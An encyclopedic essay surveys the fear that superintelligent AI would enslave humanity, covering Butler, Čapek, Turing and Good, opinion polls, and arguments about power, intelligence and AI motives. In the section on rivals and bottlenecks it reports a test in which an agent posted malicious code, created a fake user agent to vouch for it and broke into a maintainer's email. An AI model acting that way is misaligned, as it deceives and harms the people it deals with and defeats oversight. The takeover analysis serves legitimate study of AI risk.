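# The fear that superintelligent machines would enslave humanity, openly or through simulation

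## What the fear claims and where it came from

The idea that machines might rule people is older than the electronic computer. Today the fear concerns superintelligence, meaning a machine that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, from engineering to persuasion. No such machine exists yet. People who hold the fear expect that one eventually will, and that it will either enslave humanity openly or confine people in a simulated world that they mistake for the real one.

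In writing on the subject, alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people want or what is good for them. Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes. The fear is mostly about machines whose alignment has failed, but a machine could also meet this definition of alignment and rule people against their wishes for their own good.

### The chain of conditions

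"Superintelligent machines will enslave us" sounds like one prediction. It contains at least five, and each presupposes those above it:

1. Machines come to surpass people by a wide margin.
2. Their greater ability gives them power over people.
3. They have a motive to use that power to rule.
4. They keep people, when they could have killed or ignored them.
5. They hold people, either openly or by a deception that people do not see through.

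If someone gives each of these five steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 60% per step, it is about 8%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the calculation doesn't establish the real odds, but it shows how a sensible person can find every step plausible and the conclusion unlikely.

The same arithmetic can also understate how likely the outcome is, because a chain describes only one way to reach it. People might hand their decisions to machines one office at a time, even if the machines were not much more capable than they are. Or a government might use perfectly obedient machines to subjugate everyone else, which would not require the machines to have any motive to rule.

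If any of these steps fails, people avoid enslavement, but the outcome may still be bad. If machines never far surpass people, life goes on much as before. If machines gain power and have a motive to use it, but have no reason to keep anyone alive, people are wiped out instead of enslaved.

### Three senses of enslavement

Most people take "slavery" to mean forced labour, such as that of a maid working abroad for a family that has locked away her passport. She cannot quit, and she scrubs floors because of what will happen if she stops. In the machine version, people are made to work in mines, factories or repair shops for ends that are not their own.

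A person can be subject to another's unchecked will without being made to work. A tenant without a lease, for example, has a landlord who could evict him tomorrow. Even if the landlord is pleasant and has never raised the rent, the tenant thinks twice before complaining about the boiler. Political theorists in the republican tradition call the tenant's position domination, because the landlord can interfere in his choices without his control, even if the landlord never does.

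In another version of the fear, machines hold people captive by deceiving them. A nephew could do this to an old man who lives with him by hiding his letters, telling him that his friends have died and warning him that the streets are dangerous. The old man would stay inside even though the front door was unlocked. A superintelligence might do the same on a larger scale by keeping people in a simulated world, as in the film *The Matrix*.

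These senses depend on different parts of the chain. Forced labour makes no sense unless human work is worth something to the machine. Subjection needs almost no motive, because a machine that could overrule every human being puts them all in the tenant's position even if it has no interest in overruling them. Deception needs a machine willing to spend resources running a false world when it could kill its prisoners instead. So even a very good argument that machines would have no use for human miners answers only the fear of forced labour.

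### From Butler to Good

*The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed the best-known early statement of the fear on 13 June 1863, in a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who was farming sheep there and later became a novelist. He had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on machines and evolution in the nineteenth century. He had already published a dialogue about Darwin's book in the same paper.

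In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler compared the lever, the wedge and the pulley to primitive animals. He argued that machines were developing far faster than any animal ever had, and that people, by improving them, were creating humanity's successor. He predicted that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

Butler also argued that the machines would need people to build, feed and mend them, and so would look after people much as a farmer looks after his cattle. He thought people would probably be better off domesticated than wild. This was about a century before the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark about machines keeping us as pets. Butler believed the servitude had already begun, with more men every day "bound down as slaves to tend them", and he called for the immediate destruction of every machine.

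The letter is partly a joke, and it is hard to say how much of it he meant, but he developed the idea further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In it, a traveller finds a country that has destroyed its modern machinery, and three chapters reproduce the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. The treatise's author lists the colliers, stokers, coal merchants and crews of the coal ships, and asks whether more people now tend machines than tend other people. A rival Erewhonian replies that machines are only extra limbs, and that a spade lengthens a man's arm without becoming his master. The machine-breakers won and abolished every invention of the previous 271 years, a limit they agreed on after a long quarrel over a washerwoman's mangle.

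In Butler's version, machines gain power because at each step people benefit from serving them a little more, and nobody can point to the day when the machines became the masters. The machines do not scheme or hate, and they need not think. His explanation of why they would keep humans is much weaker, because it assumes that machines cannot build or repair themselves.

The word "robot" comes from the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920. His brother Josef suggested it, from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed to their lord. Čapek's robots are artificial people made of flesh, produced by the thousand in a factory whose director hopes they will free humanity from toil. Instead they rebel and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The formula for making robots has burned, and they cannot recover it themselves,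 so they order Alquist to rediscover it. The play therefore ends with humanity exterminated except for one man, who is forced to work for the robots.

Alan Turing was building computers when he took up this idea from satire and theatre. In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he supposed that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that we should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler describes in *Erewhon*. In a BBC broadcast that year, he considered the reply that people could switch off the power at strategic moments, and said that even then we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled. Turing gives no separate argument that greater ability would lead to control, and he does not mention slavery.

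I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how machines could become superintelligent. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. In most later work on alignment, researchers try to find out whether anyone can meet this condition. Good was an optimist in 1965 and opened the essay by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early.

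### A wish for servants, turned round

"Docile" is a word for livestock and servants, and it fits an older hope that machines would replace slaves so that everyone could be a master. Aristotle remarks in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. The fear is modelled on this hope but reverses the roles, making machines the masters and people the slaves.

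*Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper on British opinion by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, uses a scheme in which this pattern is general. The scheme sorts stories about AI in the English-speaking West into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope for ease, in which machines do our chores, is paired with the fear of becoming obsolete. The hope for dominance, in which machines make our side strong, is paired with the fear of an uprising, in which the machines turn on the people who built them. When the researchers showed respondents only the hope for dominance, described as smarter weapons for "our military", 34% were concerned and only 17% excited, so many people seem to see the danger without being prompted.

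In December 2023, YouGov asked 2,082 adults in Great Britain how people would treat an AI that could think or feel like a human being. Half expected people to treat it poorly, and 15% expected them to treat it well. The answers were similar when YouGov asked how a superintelligence would treat people, with 42% saying poorly and 15% saying well. One reading is that respondents were judging how the strong treat the weak, and that it made little difference to them which side was the AI.

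This history explains why servitude comes so readily to mind. Anyone who first pictures machines as slaves has only the roles of master and slave to draw on when imagining machines as the stronger party. A superintelligence could relate to us in many other ways, including indifference. But the history doesn't refute the fear, because a belief can start as the reversal of a wish and still be true.

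### What researchers warn about

Most people who study AI risk professionally do not predict forced labour. The best-known public warning is a one-sentence statement about "the risk of extinction from AI", which the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 and the heads of several leading AI companies signed. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer to one question about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. Disempowerment here means that humanity loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not anyone is harmed. Insiders who publicly dissent also tend to talk about death. A researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 said that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now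 Terrified of AI*, 2026).

Servitude appears more often in popular commentary than in the research. The technology blog Rough Type, for instance, reprinted Butler's letter with a reference to "dire new predictions about humankind's coming servitude" to intelligent machines. The researchers' usual reason for leaving servitude out is that a machine able to defeat humanity could probably also do humanity's work, and do it better. That reason applies only to forced labour. Humanity would count as disempowered if it lived under the unchecked will of machines or inside a deception, so the researchers' category of disempowerment covers the other two senses of enslavement without naming them.

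### How common the fear is

Pollsters have asked separate questions about AI and human survival, about control, and about machines becoming more powerful than people, but none of these questions is about enslavement.

For their 2019 paper, Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people online, using a market research panel and weighting the sample to match the British population. Respondents judged eight statements, one of which gave the uprising story as: "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." Of those surveyed, 44% had come across the idea in the media or in conversation. On a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, 45% chose one of the three most concerned scores and 7% chose one of the three most excited. On a similar scale for likelihood, 30% placed it at the likely end and 16% at the unlikely end. In each age group, 20% to 23% expected it to affect them in their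 lifetime.

More respondents (51%) were concerned about becoming over-reliant on machines, which would replace people in jobs and relationships, than about computers becoming more powerful. The uprising statement also covers only the first two conditions in the chain, so a respondent could agree with it and still expect the powerful computers to be excellent servants. One person came closer to the fear when the researchers asked for a plain description of AI, writing that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over".

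Those answers describe Britain before the chatbots that most people now know as AI. The most careful comparison for the present is American. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys for the website Our World in Data. It includes only surveys that recruited respondents at random, and leaves out the many polls based on panels that anyone can join. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. The research group Pew, for example, found in June 2026 that 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

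These are general attitudes, and someone can be gloomy about AI because of jobs or homework. To show how far the worry goes, Roser cites a September 2026 poll in which Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% said they were somewhat concerned. Roser concludes from the total of 73% that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair as long as "risk" can mean a small one, since people can be somewhat concerned about something they don't expect to happen.

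Polls that word the question differently get lower numbers. In a Politico poll that Landymore describes, also from September 2026, about two thirds of more than 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters the magazine *The Argument* polled in May and June called human extinction from AI likely. Only 6% put AI among their top two political issues, which suggests that for many of them the belief is somewhat removed from daily life.

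Views about control bear more directly on the fear of enslavement than views about survival, since a master's power consists in control. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But that is a view about what government should do, and a person can hold it while thinking that loss of control is improbable. A year earlier, Yahoo and YouGov asked 1,770 US adults for a forecast. According to Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 63% thought it likely that humans would be unable to control AI, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. At least some respondents, then, expected people to lose control of AI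 and survive, as they would have to for AI to enslave them.

Many Americans worry more about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full release of the September poll, 52% were more concerned about the first danger and 33% about the second.

YouGov's 2023 question about how a superintelligence would treat people is still the closest to a question about slavery. The 42% who answered "poorly" could have meant enslavement, imprisonment, killing or neglect, and 43% picked neither "well" nor "poorly". YouGov also recruits from a panel that people sign up to, the kind of sample that Roser excludes. None of these polls included a question about whether respondents expected to work for machines, live under their rule or find themselves in a simulated world. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck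 driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, was worried first about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Robots made him think of *The Terminator*, in which, as he remembered it, they "came back and killed everybody".

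## Gods and mortals: whether a great gap in ability means power over us

Turing expected machines to take control once they had outstripped people, but he gave no separate argument for that step. Most people who share his expectation reason from animals. Humans decide what happens to gorillas and chickens, apparently because humans are cleverer, and a superintelligence would be cleverer than humans. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

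1. Humans have power over other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. A superintelligence would exceed humans by as much as humans exceed other animals, or by more.
3. What intelligence did for humans against animals, it would do for a superintelligence against humans.
4. So humans would live at the mercy of a superintelligence.

People seldom state the third premise, but the conclusion depends on it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) gives a shorter version of the argument in *If We Succeed*. He writes that our intelligence gives us power over other species and that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so we face the problem of keeping power forever over things far more powerful than ourselves. He sees this as a problem to solve rather than a forecast, because he thinks machines designed on different principles could stay under control. He defines power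 as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. No one facing a machine with that power would have guaranteed protection from it.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on regulating AI, takes the first premise as given. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, supports it by citing things that no other species could have made, such as Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider. He supports the second premise by comparing brains with computers. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These figures show that minds much better than ours are physically possible, but not that anyone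 knows how to build one, since a fast processor can run an unintelligent program.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) also argue from history in *The Problem* that when people automate a mental task, machines rarely stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs took about a year to go from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

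### Gorillas, ants, children and gods

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell used the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces the passage.

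The comparison with humans and gorillas has the most evidence behind it, because it describes something that happened. It also shows that the stronger side can do harm without malice, since people who cleared forest for farms and timber mostly had nothing against gorillas. But the gorillas' position is closer to disempowerment than to slavery in the ordinary sense, because hardly anyone makes them work and they live on whatever land people leave them.

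Other writers compare us to insects. The journalist Jonathan Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, expects a superintelligence to have no more regard for us than we have for ants or spiders. The gap in ability is wider in this comparison, and the two sides have almost no relationship. People may crush ants when laying a patio, but they don't govern them or trade with them. Anyone who accepts this comparison should therefore expect machines to ignore or crush us, and should worry less about servitude.

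*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a November 2026 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, likened human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". The child is weaker but formally in charge, as people are now and gorillas never were. Hinton added that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. A familiar example is a baby, who can get two adults out of bed at night because they care what happens to it. Many alignment researchers hope to build machines that care about people in a similar way.

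Stronger parties treat weaker ones in many different ways, even when the gap in ability is the same. Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016), in *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, catalogued the games that adults play with children, experts with novices and humans with animals, and asked which of them a superintelligence might play with us. Their list includes peek-a-boo, hamster wheels, birdwatching, hunting and bullfighting. A person who buys a hamster a wheel and a person who shoots a deer have about the same advantage over the animals.

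The comparison with gods, unlike the animal comparisons, gives a superintelligence a motive to rule as well as the power to do so. Gods in myths want things from mortals, such as obedience, sacrifice and praise, and they punish people who withhold them. The motive comes from these myths, and greater ability does not imply it.

### De Garis's artilects

Hugo de Garis, who directed an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, takes the comparison with gods almost literally in *The Artilect War*. He calls his future machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects", and expects people to be able to build them this century.

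De Garis first estimates the capacity of a human brain. It has about 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to roughly 10⁴ others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. For the machine, he extends Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, until a single atom stores one bit. A handheld object would then store about 10²⁴ bits. If each bit could switch in a quadrillionth of a second, the object would process about 10³⁹ bits a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰. He concludes that a handheld artilect would have a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times the capacity of a human brain. For an artilect the size of an asteroid, he puts the ratio at 10³⁶.

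De Garis expected storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, but no such device exists. A bigger problem is that he compares switching rates, which are not the same as intelligence. He partly concedes this, writing that the best supercomputers of his day were already close to his figure for the brain yet far from intelligent by human standards. He relies on future neuroscience to supply the missing design.

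He expects the prospect of artilects to divide humanity before anyone has built one. The people he calls Cosmists want to build them because they find human concerns petty beside a universe billions of years old, and they treat the project as a scientist's religion. Businesses and rival defence ministries also push for artilects to be built. Terrans want to stop them, because an advanced artilect might come to see people as pests and wipe them out, and its behaviour would be too complex for anyone to rule that out. A third camp, the Cyborgs, hope to become artilects themselves by adding parts to their own brains, and Terrans count them as enemies too.

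De Garis expects war because Terrans could not win once artilects exist, so they would have to strike first. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives. Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis extends a line through the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million), and concludes that billions would die. Three wars are too few to establish a trend, especially when two of them were a generation apart, and no war since 1945 has come close to the death toll on that line. When he asks his audiences to vote on whether to build artilects, they split roughly in half.

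De Garis does not mention slavery. His artilects might exterminate people, or might leave the planet and ignore them, and a machine with a trillion trillion times human capacity would hardly need human labour. In his forecast, people do most of the killing, over machines that may not exist yet. That part of his argument does not depend on his ratio being right, because people only have to believe that such machines are coming and that the other side can't be trusted.

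### Two meanings of "godlike"

When de Garis writes about building gods, he mostly means beings of enormous ability. But believers also think that a god has rightful authority and that mortals therefore ought to obey it. It is easy to slide from the claim about ability to the claim about authority.

Some theologians and philosophers do connect great ability with goodness. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) describes the philosopher Richard Swinburne's view that God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and that God's goodness follows from the knowledge and the freedom. A being that knows everything knows which action is best, and a being free of irrational influences does what it believes to be best. Nobody has a comparable argument for machines. A superintelligence might know exactly what people consider good and still pursue whatever goals its training gave it. In the lecture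 that Field describes, Hinton said that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things".

Good intentions alone would not give a superintelligent machine authority over us. Even the best surgeon in the country needs a patient's consent before she operates. The fear of enslavement is a fear of great ability without the right to use it on us. Whether a kind machine could ever acquire that right is a separate question, which Luck approaches through a comparison with God.

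Psychologists have found that people associate AI with gods. In *God-like robots* (2020), Nicolas Spatola and Karolina Urbanska report two experiments. In the first, participants rated how positively and negatively they felt about various beings. Their ratings of AI and robots clustered with those of divine beings, while their ratings of humans clustered with those of animals. In the second, participants had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words, just after a hidden word flashed on the screen. When the hidden word referred to a god or an artificial being, they recognised religious words faster than neutral ones. These results show that people connect the two ideas, but not that anyone believes AI is divine.

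In eight experiments published in 2023, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright prompted some of their 2,462 participants to think about God, then offered them recommendations from humans or AI on matters ranging from food to mutual funds and dental procedures. People who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider the AI's advice. Luck cites this study as a sign of a positive parallel between AI and God, but Karataş and Cutright explain the result differently. They found that thinking about God made people feel small and reminded them that humans make mistakes, and they found no support for the idea that people saw God and AI as similarly mysterious. The participants seem to have become more open to AI because they lost some confidence in human advisers, not because they worshipped the machine.

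James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that talk of machine gods serves the companies that make AI. He writes that executives who warn of a godlike machine while racing to build one present themselves as the only people fit to handle it. In his view, this helps them avoid democratic control and raise money, as when Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI. He argues that such talk also draws attention away from people whom ordinary software already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates.

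O'Sullivan gives a good reason to distrust a chief executive who talks this way, but his argument can't show that the warnings are false. Butler and Turing gave similar warnings and had no AI company to promote, and not everyone who gives them today wants AI companies left unregulated. In written testimony to the US Senate, Russell called for licensing AI providers and removing unsafe systems from the market (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). O'Sullivan's point about authority is stronger. If people come to think of a machine as a god, its makers can start to look like priests and gain political authority that nobody elected them to hold.

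### How humans came out on top

Carlsmith calls the argument from animals "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring power. Humans also had language, tools and a culture that each generation could add to, and a single person without any of these would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human control over animals is still incomplete, and cities have fought rats for centuries without getting rid of them.

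The example of the mice weakens the first premise, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Unlike early humans, who had no civilisation to inherit from chimpanzees, a superintelligence would start with ours, because its makers would train it on human writing and connect it to human machines.

Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that people will control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans. People can also test a system, reject it and try again. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly object to treating AI as a separate species. Control over development helps only as far as people can steer well. Developers now train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and Hinton warned in his lecture that a system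 can learn to give answers people like without learning to pursue the goals its developers intended.

Mike Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that the comparison depicts helplessness without explaining how it would come about. Anyone who uses it, he argues, should name what the machine can do and explain how that turns into power over people who may resist. The specific abilities matter because a machine could write better poetry than any living person without threatening any government. Carlsmith at least names the abilities he has in mind, which are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

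### What no intelligence can predict

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows why a superintelligence could not foresee everything. Some people imagine that it would, and that resistance would therefore be pointless. Heninger considers a simplified pinball table with three round disks near the top and asks how long anyone could predict the path of a ball bouncing between them.

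Suppose the ball's position is uncertain by a tiny distance *e*. When the ball hits a disk of radius *R*, the disk's curve makes the angle at which it strikes uncertain by at least *e/R*, and the bounce doubles that uncertainty. By the time the ball has crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, its possible paths are at least (2*L*/*R*) × *e* apart. With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce and is at least 5ᴺ × *e* after *N* bounces.

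An error the size of an atom in the ball's position, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to half a centimetre after 11 bounces and 2.4 cm after 12. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball might strike the next disk in the centre or miss it altogether. A person who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces. A machine a million times more precise could track it for only eight or nine bounces more, and quantum mechanics prevents any large improvement at that scale.

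Systems like this, in which small errors grow exponentially, are called chaotic. Weather is chaotic too, and nobody can forecast it in detail more than about two weeks ahead. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's calculation, notes that a forecaster can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, much as people know January will be cold without knowing which day it will snow.

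The calculation is sound, but it shows a limit on prediction, not on power. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to this kind of argument, points out that humans live in the same chaotic world and still manage to plan. It adds that people can control some systems they can't predict. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration will hold it upright. Heninger says good pinball players do something similar. They keep the ball away from the disks by catching it with the flippers and sending it up ramps they know.

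Rulers, too, can control people without knowing in advance what each one will do. A prison governor can't predict which prisoner will start a fight, so he relies on walls, guards and locked doors. Chaos would stop a superintelligence from dictating the next century's events in detail, but not from building the equivalent of a prison.

### One scale or many

The second premise assumes that we can compare minds by intelligence. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, denies this in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. He expects machines to think differently from us without being above us.

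Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on *Human Compatible*, that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell's point is that an animal can lose control of its future, as chimpanzees have, to a species that beats it at only some things. He agrees with Kelly that intelligence has no single scale. *If We Succeed* says there will be no single moment at which AI exceeds human intelligence, because its abilities vary so much from one kind of task to another.

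Kelly also claimed that a general-purpose mind could not match specialised ones. Recent results count against this. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The first version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, ran to 17.4 million lines, which Anthropic then used Claude to cut to 76,000.

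This is a superhuman achievement, but mathematics suits machines unusually well. A computer can check every line of a proof, so a model can fail thousands of times in private until the check confirms a correct one. Someone trying to take over a country has no such check, has to act on incomplete information against people who react, and may get only one attempt. A machine could therefore be far better than people at mathematics long before it was better than them at politics.

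A much stronger player can also have weaknesses that a weaker one can exploit. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that his group had studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would have given a human opponent no trouble. The finding shows that a huge rating does not guarantee victory over every lower-rated player, but it is three years old and concerns programs that only play Go, so we can infer little from it about the weaknesses of a future superintelligence.

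### Rivals and bottlenecks

A ruler only has to be better than his rivals at whatever decides the contest between them, not know everything or be best at everything. This is the best reply to both the pinball argument and Kelly's, but it also means the machine has to be compared with stronger rivals. These would be states and companies with armies, money and AI systems of their own, rather than single humans who are slower and more forgetful than the machine.

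Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that advanced AI will be transformative, but they expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. A hospital or a tax office can take years to adopt a new system, however good it is. If machines gained power mainly because institutions like these adopted them, people would have time to notice trouble and respond. They contrast their position with the belief that a superintelligence would easily overcome such bottlenecks.

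Much of the disagreement is about whether slow institutions could constrain a machine that was trying to get around them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, gave a small example when he spoke alongside Hinton in November 2026. According to Field, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing an agent based on Claude earlier that year when the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge. To get past the project's maintainers, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and it broke into a maintainer's email.

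The GitHub case shows the sort of mechanism Brock asked for, but on a tiny scale. Fooling or pressuring a few people over one piece of code is much easier than subduing a government that knows it is under attack. Christiano thinks there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". That is one informed person's judgement, and the GitHub case supports only a small part of it.

Ability also gives power only to those with some means of acting on the world. A genius in a locked cell is at the mercy of a far less able guard. AI systems are not confined in this way. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that they could already send email, buy goods online and hire people to carry out tasks.

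## Why a machine might want power over people

A superintelligence that could take power from people would still need a reason to do it. Several scientists think that expecting a clever machine to like being in charge, as many humans do, rests on a mistake about where the liking for power comes from. The expectation is natural because humans are the most intelligent creatures we know of.

### The evolutionary objection

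The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 article in Popular Science, that people who expect a robot takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He thinks we have as much reason to fear that clever machines will enslave us as to fear that jet planes will carry off our cattle because they fly better than eagles. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, a competitive process that combined reasoning with urges to beat rivals and gather resources. A machine designed by people need not have those urges. It could be like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

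The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), with evidence from other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun conclude that the drive to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

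These examples are good evidence that a mind can be clever without wanting to rule, but they don't show what any particular machine will want. If intelligence doesn't determine a machine's goals, it doesn't guarantee harmless ones either. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) states it roughly as the claim that there is no intrinsic relationship between a system's intelligence and its final goals. Zador and LeCun write that a machine's intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", but that is reassuring only if people can reliably set those goals.

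### Natural selection or breeding

The objection also depends on the assumption that machines do not evolve, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disputes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection needs only three things: individuals that differ, differences that affect survival and reproduction, and offspring that resemble their parents. AI systems arguably meet all three. Companies build models that differ, customers and armies keep some and drop others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into the next generation. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour systems that deceive, gain power and pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

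*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, applies the word "selfish" unusually broadly, to any trait that expands AI's influence at human expense. By this definition, a system that automates a job and leaves people unemployed has behaved selfishly, even if it has no idea what a human is. Competition could spread this kind of selfishness, and people could lose control of their future as a result, much as Butler imagined. But a system can be selfish in this sense without wanting to rule people.

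In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. They argue that the resulting traits depend on who controls reproduction. In the wild, animals that looked after their own interests usually left more descendants. But dog breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from breeding, and most breeds became meek. AI developers likewise decide which systems to release, copy and discard, and they try to remove behaviour that alarms customers.

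Breeding does not guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could select AI systems for lethality, as people have bred some dogs for fighting. Breeding can also leave old instincts in place. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, an essay for the website Human Progress, Boudry observes that cattle still fight fiercely at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. He wants developers to build machines without any trace of an instinct for self-preservation. Developers have an advantage over cattle breeders because they don't start with an animal that already has this instinct.

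In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels raise a more serious difficulty. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control, and they doubt that breeding will keep AI tame. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether the farmer stays in charge, but AI developers select for cognitive capacity. That may erode control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the research was done.

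Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have improved for decades, until no grandmaster could beat them, and are no harder to control than before. He also examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, which Müller and his colleagues see as a step towards an ecosystem. The agents that produce successors are mostly those that do well on coding tests chosen by people. He contrasts it with Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites appeared without anyone selecting for them. Boudry accepts that AI systems reproducing like this outside a laboratory would be dangerous, and he thinks it will probably happen at some point. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner.

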